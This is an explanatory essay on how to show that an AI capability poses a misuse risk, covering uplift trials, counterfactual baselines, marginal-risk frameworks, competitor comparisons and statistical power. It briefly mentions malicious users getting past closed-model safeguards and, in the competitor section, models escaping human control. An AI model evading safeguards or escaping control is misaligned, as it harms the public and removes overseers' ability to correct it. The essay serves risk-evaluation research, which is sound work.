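# How to establish that an AI capability poses a risk: baselines, counterfactual access and effect sizes

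## What has to be shown before an AI capability counts as a risk

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them for knowledge and skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Showing that a model makes a harm more likely requires comparing what people can do with it to what they could have done without it. A high test score is therefore not enough to establish a risk, because the comparison needs evidence about both situations.

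Suppose a model correctly answers a hard question in virology. The question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks why, which is the sort of problem a specialist solves from years at the bench. A commentator reads about the answer and concludes that the model makes a biological attack more likely. That may be true, but the reasoning runs together three claims:

- The capability claim: the model can produce a given output.
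- The uplift claim: a person achieves more with the model than the same person would have achieved without it.
- The harm claim: because people have access to the model, harm in the world becomes more likely.

The correct answer supports the capability claim for that one question but does not settle the other two claims. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) similarly divided safety testing into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They called capability testing "critical, but insufficient". In their misinformation example, a test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how the application labels them. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on things like fact-checking institutions.

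### What each step needs

To support the capability claim, testers need outputs from the model and someone competent to grade them. The outputs usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, or from red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful material out of the model. Testers also have to elicit the model's best performance, or they will underestimate the capability. Neither benchmarks nor red-teaming provide much evidence about what users can do with the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

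A good answer from a model may not make a person more capable. The person might have found the same answer with a search engine. They might not have known enough to ask the question, since whoever wrote it for the test had already worked out which details mattered. They might be unable to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. And the answer covers one step of a job that may also take hands-on skill and equipment.

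A benchmark could understate a model's help as easily as overstate it. Earlier benchmark studies mostly tested single-shot answers, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), whereas a real user can ask follow-up questions for hours. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) said they ran their trial because models did well on biological benchmarks but nobody knew whether that helped novices in a physical laboratory.

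So testing the uplift claim requires comparing people who do a task with the model to people who do it without. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on what the model wrote.

The harm claim needs another kind of evidence, because a trial with volunteers measures only what volunteers can do. The claim also depends on how many people want to cause the harm, whether they would use the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and whether the step it helps with is the one that was holding them back. A modest uplift on the last real obstacle could add much more danger than a large uplift on a step that never stopped anybody. Trials can't settle these questions, so analysts also need incident records, the history of attacks, and forecasts.

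### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through what they call potential outcomes. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, credits the formal idea to Jerzy Neyman, who used it for randomised experiments in 1923; Rubin himself extended it to other studies in 1974. Take one person, one task and one date on which somebody scores the result. Write Y(1) for the score this person would get with access to the AI system, and Y(0) for the score the same person would get on the same date without it. The uplift for that person is

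Y(1) − Y(0).

Y(0), the counterfactual, is the outcome for people who don't have the AI system but still have books, websites and perhaps other software. The choice of which resources to allow them can change the result a good deal.

Nobody can observe both scores, because a person who gets the system produces Y(1) and never Y(0). *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes this as a logical limit as well as a statistical one, so a longer study or more precise measurement would not recover the missing score. Testing the same person first without AI and then with it would not recover it either, because they have had practice by the second attempt. The usual remedy, as in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), is to observe several people and compare those who got the treatment with those who did not.

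How the groups come about then matters a great deal. Here are four people with invented scores out of ten, including the scores that no real researcher could see:

| Person | With AI, Y(1) | Without AI, Y(0) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | +1 |

If Ben and Dev, who already know the field, use the AI system because they like new software, users average 7 points and non-users 2.5, so the system seems to add 4.5 points. If Ana and Carla use it instead because they need the help, users average 5 and non-users 7.5, so the system seems to make people perform worse. The true average effect is +1 point in both cases.

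If a researcher picks the two users at random, there are six possible draws, which give differences of −2.5, −0.5, 1, 1, 2.5 and 4.5. These average exactly 1, the true effect, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. With only four people, any single draw can still be far from the true effect, which is the main argument for larger trials.

The average also hides the fact that the system made Dev worse and helped Ana most. An employer may want only the average from a productivity study, but as Vaccaro and colleagues note, research on misuse is more concerned with the worst case, a determined person whom the system helps a lot.

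According to *An introduction to Causal Modelling*, Y(1) and Y(0) are well defined only if the treatment is one well-specified thing and one person's result does not depend on who else received it. Both conditions can be hard to meet in studies of AI systems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of such studies and heard that a provider can change a model or its filters in the middle of a study without telling anyone. "Access to the model" may then mean something different in the third month than it did in the first. Participants also talk to each other, and someone with AI access may pass on what they learned to a friend without it.

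### How a trial makes the comparison

A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance alone to a treatment arm, which gets AI access, or a control arm, which does not. As Rubin explains, randomisation balances the arms, in expectation, on every trait that people bring with them, including those that nobody thought to measure. It works only if recruiters cannot foresee the next assignment, because a recruiter who knows that the next place is in the control arm might hold back a promising volunteer. The checklist in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guideline for reporting medical trials, therefore includes an item on how investigators concealed the assignment sequence.

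The arms should differ only in AI access. If the treatment arm also gets a training course, nobody can separate the effect of the course from that of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, even if they barely use the AI system. Heavy users differ from light users in skill and motivation, so dropping light users from the treatment arm would bring back the bias that randomisation removed. The analysis therefore measures the effect of having access, however much people use it.

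Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. In a drug trial, patients can take identical pills, but in an AI trial, participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues report that participants' expectations may affect how they perform. People in the control arm may become discouraged or try harder to prove a point. Researchers can still blind the assessors by removing names and any trace of the arm from the submissions and shuffling their order. Blinding assessors matters most when marking requires judgement.

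The primary endpoint is the one outcome that researchers name in advance as the main test of the trial. Most trials record many outcomes, such as whether people finished, how long they took and how many intermediate steps they managed. With so many outcomes, one may favour the treatment arm by chance. CONSORT therefore calls for researchers to specify the endpoint's exact variable, how it is summarised and when it is measured.

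Preregistration records a dated study plan before the first participant enrols. Readers can then check whether the researchers switched endpoints after seeing the data or left out endpoints with disappointing results. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a policy of considering only trials that had been registered before enrolment began. Public registration is awkward when the plan describes a route to a dangerous capability, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes host a restricted-access registry and review designs before data collection begins.

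### Four kinds of validity

A trial can still go wrong in many ways even when its randomisation is well run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* groups the possible failures under four headings from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and adds a principle about openness and repeatability.

A trial has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose graders mark written laboratory plans, and the treatment arm submits longer and more fluent ones. If fluency earns marks, the scores partly measure writing quality. The measure can also be too narrow. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers must restrict participants to a particular route through a misuse scenario to make a study feasible, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

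A study has internal validity if it correctly establishes whether AI access caused the difference it measured. A particular threat in AI trials is that almost everyone can use a chatbot. Someone in a drug trial's control arm probably can't get the drug, but someone in an internet-only control arm can open a chatbot in another browser tab. Each person who does this raises the control arm's score and shrinks the measured uplift. Dropout can have the same effect if the weakest members of the control arm give up.

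External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and models. It is a permanent difficulty in studying misuse because researchers cannot recruit the malicious actors they worry about. They recruit students and professionals instead, who have different motives and less at stake. By the time the results appear, users may also have moved on to a newer model and become better at using it.

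Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support the conclusion. Suppose a developer runs a trial with ten people in each arm, finds no statistically significant difference and announces that its model gives no uplift. A trial this small might well have missed a large effect, so the developer can only report a wide range of possible effects.

Strength under one heading does not make up for weakness under another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".

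### The word "uplift"

The same work rightly criticises organisations for using "uplift" to mean different things. By its account, RAND, an American research organisation, applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without defining a method, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no person in the comparison. Data scientists use "uplift modelling" to mean predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment.

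Study designs vary just as much. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a classroom exercise with no controlled estimate, randomised comparisons of teams, and a laboratory trial with eight participants. Several studies in the table found no significant uplift. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because the name implies an improvement that some trials do not show. AI access can also lower performance, as it did for Dev. The term "uplift" is least misleading when it covers improvement, decline and no change.

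A claim that an AI capability poses a risk also needs to state what is being compared, which a study's name may not make clear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer's report on its model Beam, describes a "human uplift trial" in which each participant worked with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Because every participant had a model, the researchers could blind them by hiding its identity behind an alias, which is rarely possible in this field. This design can show which of the two models helps more, but it cannot measure how much either one helps compared with having no model, because no group worked without one.

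## What to compare with: the internet, existing AI models or human experts

A new AI model may help people far more than a search engine does but hardly more than last year's chatbot. Anyone who claims the model poses a risk therefore has to say what people would have used instead.

### The marginal-risk framework

The general demand for a baseline goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor their use, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Critics worried that this would help scammers, hackers and makers of biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the important quantity was marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk of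 deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

They did not invent the comparison. They cited two studies, also from 2024, which had found that language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information for biological attacks. What they added was a procedure for any kind of misuse, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

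1. **Threat identification.** Analysts name the misuse, the people who would commit it, their resources and their method. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
2. **Existing risk.** They describe how much of this harm people could do, or already do, without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** They list what already stands in the way, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** They look for evidence of what open models add, given those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and so does one that writes scam emails which filters catch anyway.
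5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** They consider how defences could improve in response, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** They state what the analysis takes for granted, for example how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons. Six of the seven were incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. The incomplete analyses also helped explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since researchers had analysed different steps and made different assumptions about the rest.

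Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. For automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security holes, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to make it fail, and defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models. Their assessment covered the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it needs redoing as models improve.

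Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images faked without the subject's consent, judging the marginal risk considerable even though the harm was old. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, and people had used a Telegram bot to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and once someone shared an adapted model, people with no particular skill could use it.

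The framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk and covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already thought of. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Information that is already online

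One of the seven studies found that open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information is on the public internet. People often generalize this point to argue that a model adds no risk if the information it gives is public, because anyone who wants that information could have got it anyway.

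The argument that information is already online works for a fact that appears in the first search result. It is much weaker when finding and using the information takes a lot of work. Suppose someone wants to repair an old motorcycle, and the manual and hundreds of forum posts are online. They need search skill, because they may not know what the faulty part is called. They also have to synthesise what they find, because three posts disagree and only one applies to their engine. If the engine still won't start and no page describes its symptoms, they have to troubleshoot. All of this takes time, and many people would give up. A model that guides them through the repair in an evening has changed what they can do, even though every fact it used was public.

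The case of the faked images follows the same logic. Photoshop was already available, and what changed was how little skill people needed.

This reply shows only that a model could add risk. A model can also mislead a beginner and waste their time, so someone has to measure whether it helps on balance. The reply also doesn't address Kapoor and colleagues' separate objection that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack.

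So it makes little sense to ask whether information is "available" without saying to whom. Counterfactual access is the information and help that a stated actor, with stated resources, could obtain and put to use within a stated time if the AI system did not exist. Changing any of these can change the result, as in these invented success rates for a single task:

| Actor and time allowed | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
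|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone, one week | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Novice working alone, one year | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Funded team of specialists, one week | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Here the model mostly saves time, so a trial with a generous deadline would miss half of its effect on novices, and a trial with specialists would miss most of it. Published results often give readers too little detail to notice this. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports on their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

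Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, comes close to fully defining the comparison. One of its capability thresholds (levels of capability that the company thinks call for stronger safeguards) concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether it covers work that the team could have finished in ten years without the model.

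### Which baseline answers which question

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe several possible baselines and note that the right one depends on the purpose. Here are the main ones, together with two that matter mostly in trials:

| What the comparison group has | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| The internet without AI | How much AI has added altogether |
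| The AI models of a fixed date, such as 2023 | How much AI has added since then |
| The internet and the AI models already available | How much one more release adds |
| The developer's previous model | How much an upgrade adds |
| A competitor's model | Whether a similar model is already on offer elsewhere |
| A human expert or mentor | How close the model comes to expert help |

The measured effect of AI can vary widely with the choice of comparison. Suppose a trial finds that 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 22% with the internet and existing models, and 25% with the internet and a new model. AI as a whole adds 15 percentage points, of which the new model adds 3. A developer deciding whether to release the model might reasonably look at the 3 points, but a government deciding how much to spend on defences should look at the 15, since it has to cope with all the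 models.

Researchers also use a no-AI baseline outside trials. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate each part of an attack scenario as if nobody used language models, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. They then estimate how much using language models adds.

Comparisons with existing models have to cover the models that people can get. An open-weight model counts in full because nobody can withdraw it. A closed model counts only to the extent that malicious users can get past its safeguards. In discussing the choice between open and restricted release, Kapoor and colleagues similarly argued that analysts should check how well the restrictions work before assuming that a closed model is safe.

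Human experts can serve as a baseline in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them. Evaluators often set a model's score against the score that experts get on the same questions. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these human baselines need more rigour and transparency before such comparisons mean much. Even a sound one compares the model with a person, so it supports the capability claim and leaves the uplift claim open. (Studies of persuasion are different, because there the AI does the persuading itself and human persuaders are the natural comparison.)

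The other way is to give the control group a human mentor. This shows how good the model's help is. If a mentor raises a novice's success rate by 40 points over the internet alone and a model raises it by 30, the model provides three quarters of the mentor's benefit. But most novices who wanted to do harm could not find a willing expert, so for them the counterfactual is still the internet and the model's uplift is the full 30 points. A developer who reported only that the model did worse than a mentor would be hiding that uplift.

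### Is an internet-only group still realistic?

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary links, so a control group with internet access has some AI help unless researchers remove it. If they do, participants work with a version of the web that fewer and fewer people use. Paskov and colleagues heard that AI tools are now so much a part of everyday work that it is hard to define a realistic comparison. Some studies allowed the control group only basic search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even a "no AI" group has some technology that affects the result.

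If a developer cancelled one release, people would use another chatbot, so an internet-only control group is a poor guide to the effect of that release. It is still the right group for measuring the total effect of AI. If the control group can use existing AI models and gets more help from them every year, the measured uplift will shrink even while people become more capable. An internet-only group is an imperfect substitute for people without AI, because participants who are used to chatbots may be out of practice at searching. Researchers who have the resources should run both control groups, and those who don't should say which of the two effects they are measuring.

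The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted conventions for choosing a comparison. Researchers would state which earlier technology or way of working the AI system replaces, give control groups standard sets of tools in common settings, and pick the comparison that fits the decision at hand.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

Even in a well-chosen control group, participants do not always follow the rules. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect cheating, especially in internet-only groups.

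Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, so the true difference is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a chatbot and benefits as much as the treatment group does, the control group's success rate rises to 15%. The trial then shows a difference of 15 points, and the uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2. A developer hoping to show that a model is harmless would benefit from failing to prevent this, which is a good reason to ask how researchers who found a small effect kept their control group from using AI.

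Practitioners suggested several precautions. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network, and the 2025 laboratory trial blocked AI tools for its control group. They can keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from different places, which also stops treated participants from passing on what they have learned. They can also monitor participants' AI use and, at the end, let them admit to having used it without losing their payment or facing any other penalty.

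Some practitioners would exclude participants who admit to breaking the rules, but that can bring back the same kind of bias as dropping light users from the treatment arm. It is safer to report how many people broke the rules and to show the result with and without them.

Paying participants for success makes all of this worse. Researchers want participants to try hard, as a real attacker would, but the same reward gives the control group a reason to cheat. A short session in a supervised room reduces the problem but is less like real use, which may go on for months.

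### Small steps that add up

Suppose five models come out one after another, and each makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed at some harmful task as the one before. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles the success rate. If it compares each model with its predecessor, it gets 1.3 every time and never adds the safeguards. But the increases compound. The ratios relative to a world with no AI are about 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.7, so the third model would have triggered the safeguards under that comparison.

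The steps also grow in absolute terms. If 4% of people succeeded initially, the first model adds 1.2 percentage points and the fifth adds 3.4, though each multiplies the success rate by 1.3. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so if deaths from each rose by 5%, the rise in heart attacks would cost many more lives.

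*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models can help in judging one release, but calls it a "slippery slope" for developers of open models to make releases depend on that comparison.

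A moving baseline is also easy to game. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can shrink each increase in risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. If ten companies each added 1% to the risk every month, the total would grow by about 10% a month. The post acknowledges in a footnote that adding the risks up this way can overstate the danger of many developers working at once, because their models may fail for the same reasons and some disasters need only one cause.

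A fixed baseline avoids the problem but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that a developer with a fixed standard could fall behind less careful rivals. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes harder to interpret each year. But the report acknowledges that moving baselines can produce "risk creep". Developers still use different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

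My own arithmetic aside, none of this makes the comparison with existing models wrong.

Comparing a new model with existing AI models correctly measures the effect of that release. A second comparison, against a baseline from a fixed date, would show the combined effect of all releases since then.

### Comparing with a competitor's model

Some companies go further and let a rival's behaviour affect their own safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the organisations referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

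OpenAI's provision was the most detailed. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause and promised to press the US government for regulation. Meta asked whether a catastrophe would be impossible without "this particular model", so a model could pass the test because a rival's model would serve the same purpose. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools in general, which might include other companies' models.

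The case for these provisions is reasonable. If a terrorist can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model take time and money but may prevent very little harm. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones lose the chance to do useful safety research.

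The trouble is that a company would have to know a great deal to apply this reasoning safely. It would need to know how capable the rival model is, when developers struggle to establish that even for their own models. It would need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and companies keep some of those secret. It would then have to show that relaxing its own safeguards leaves the total risk about the same. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say, that depends on three conditions:

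- Malicious users know about the riskier model. They may know only the famous one.
- They can switch to it easily. An open model may be harder to set up than a chatbot they already use.
- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since models have different strengths.

The reasoning is even weaker for risks other than misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches and harms more people. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

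Measuring risk against the least careful developer also creates bad incentives, because that developer then sets the standard for everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing increases in risk relative to competitors to justify deployment.

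These objections seem stronger than the case in favour, at least when a company makes the judgement alone and in private. Even if a comparison with a rival's model shows that one more release adds little risk, the resulting level of risk may still be unacceptable.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set a high level of future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not keep up. The company now starts from a lower level and promises to go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead, while keeping the safeguards it already has. It also publishes regular Risk Reports that assess both overall and marginal risk. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Williams and Freund welcome the openness but note that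 the company still largely assesses itself. Publishing both assessments at least lets outsiders see when small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

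## Effect size, statistical power and multiple tests

After choosing a comparison group, researchers run the trial and measure two success rates, one with AI and one without. They then have to report how large the difference is and whether chance could explain it.

### Ratios, differences and odds

The uplift ratio, U, is performance with AI divided by performance without it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose it as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it is easy to grasp (a U of 5 means five times the performance) and partly because it has no units, so people can compare results from different tasks. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% is odds of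 4.

These measures can rank the same results differently, as some invented success rates show:

| Without AI | With AI | U | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 point | 2.0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 6.0 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 4.1 |

The first two rows have the same U, but if 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 10 successes in the first case and 400 in the second. The third row has twice the U of the second but less than a tenth of its risk difference, so whether the second or third looks more dangerous depends on the measure.

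Estimating total harm requires the risk difference, because it gives the number of extra successes. The ratio shows changes in rare events more clearly. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is less than one percentage point, but it makes success ten times as likely, which matters a lot if a single success would be catastrophic.

U has a ceiling because success rates cannot exceed 100%. If 40% of people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 2.5, however good the model is. When the outcome is a score, U also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 gives a U of 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead, the same rise would be from 1 to 3, giving a U of 3. So the claim that U allows comparisons across different measures holds only when a score of zero means no ability at all.

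The odds ratio is close to U when success is rare but can be much larger when success is common. A reader who mistakes the 6.0 in the second row for an uplift ratio would think the model is three times as helpful as it is. A report can avoid this problem by giving both success rates, from which readers can calculate all three measures.

### When nobody in the control arm succeeds

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, calculating U requires dividing by zero, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite. They call this a "novel-capability flag". In their view, it marks a system that has turned someone incapable into a real threat and therefore needs the highest level of scrutiny.

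That would be reasonable if researchers knew that the true success rate without AI was zero, but they know only that a few people tried and failed. If each person has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that ten people all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a task that a quarter of people can do without AI.

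For n people who all fail, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With more than about 30 people, 3/n is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. Researchers use it in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean that the drug never causes it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked and for how long. The same questions apply to an uplift trial that gave ten controls a weekend for a task that takes a month.

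A small trial can easily show uplift from a useless model. If 10% of people succeed with or without AI and each arm has ten people, the control arm will have no successes in 35% of trials, and the AI arm will have at least one in 65%. Both will happen in 23% of trials, and the uplift, measured as a ratio of success rates, will then be infinite.

The flag also depends on how many controls the researchers recruit. If the true success rate without AI is 1%, the chance that every control fails is about 90% with ten controls but only 5% with 300. A single success in the larger group would make U finite, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

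*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists several ways round a zero in the control group. Take a trial in which three of ten people succeed with AI and none of ten without it:

- Researchers can report only the risk difference, which is 30 points.
- They can make a continuity correction, which adds a small number to every count. Adding half a success and half a failure to each arm gives a U of 7. Adding a tenth of each gives 31, so the answer depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.
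- They can use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of what was plausible beforehand. If every success rate was equally plausible, there is a 95% probability that the control rate is below 24%. A prior worth eight earlier failures lowers that to 15%.

The risk difference seems the best of these for a small trial, since it needs no invented data. The novel-capability flag makes more sense after a few hundred controls have failed, when the upper bound on their success rate is about 1%.

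### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually start by assuming that AI access makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if that assumption and the rest of the analysis are right. If it falls below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%, they call the result statistically significant. At that level, a trial has a 5% chance of a false positive when AI access makes no difference. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing such an effect.

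*Statistical primer*, a guide to planning trials, gives a formula for the number of people needed in each arm. For a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power it is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and both are larger under stricter standards.

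If AI raises success from 10% to 20%, p̄ is 0.15. The first term in the bracket is 0.99 and the second is 0.42. Their sum is 1.41. Squaring that gives 1.99, and dividing by 0.1² gives about 200 people per arm. If AI raises success from 1% to 2%, U is still 2, but the formula gives about 2,300 people per arm. For a rise from 40% to 80%, 23 per arm are enough. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives a worked example in which comparing repeat-operation rates of 5% and 10% after ankle fractures requires 433 people per arm.

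At the last three of those baselines, which are 10% or lower, each trial would produce, on average, between 20 and 23 successes in the control arm and about twice as many in the other. A trial needs enough successes, and when success is rare, it takes thousands of participants to get them.

Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing from a small trial of a very hard task. With 20 people per arm and a true success rate of 1% without AI, a model that doubled the rate would leave both arms with no successes in 55% of trials. With a model that had no effect, this would happen in 67% of trials, so the result barely helps to distinguish the two models. Low success rates also removed much of the statistical power of the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

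Researchers can avoid this problem by grading how far each person got, since everyone then contributes information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people) when the likely effect is unknown. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power at a 5% significance level takes roughly 100 to 175 people per arm. But a model that helps people get further may not help them finish, and the risk of harm depends on whether they finish.

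According to the same guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect. This is a serious problem for misuse research, which focuses on the worst case.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that power matters less in a descriptive study, which observes how people work with AI without testing a hypothesis. It says large studies are still better because they are more likely to capture the important interactions.

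### Why small trials exaggerate

Low power makes a trial likely to miss a real effect, and makes the effects it does find look larger than they are.

Suppose a model truly raises success from 10% to 20%, and a trial tests it with 25 people per arm. Researchers often analyse such small trials with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. At this size, a difference must be at least 24 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant result in favour of the model will therefore report more than double the true increase of 10 points.

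Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. A European food-safety panel explains in the *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel* that it occurs because an estimate must pass a threshold to count as a discovery. Large trials have much less of this inflation because their estimates vary less, and most pass the threshold without being pushed up by chance.

There is good evidence that this happens in medicine. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, cites an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials. A 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, should contain the true effect in 95% of studies. Among trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, it did so only about 90% of the time.

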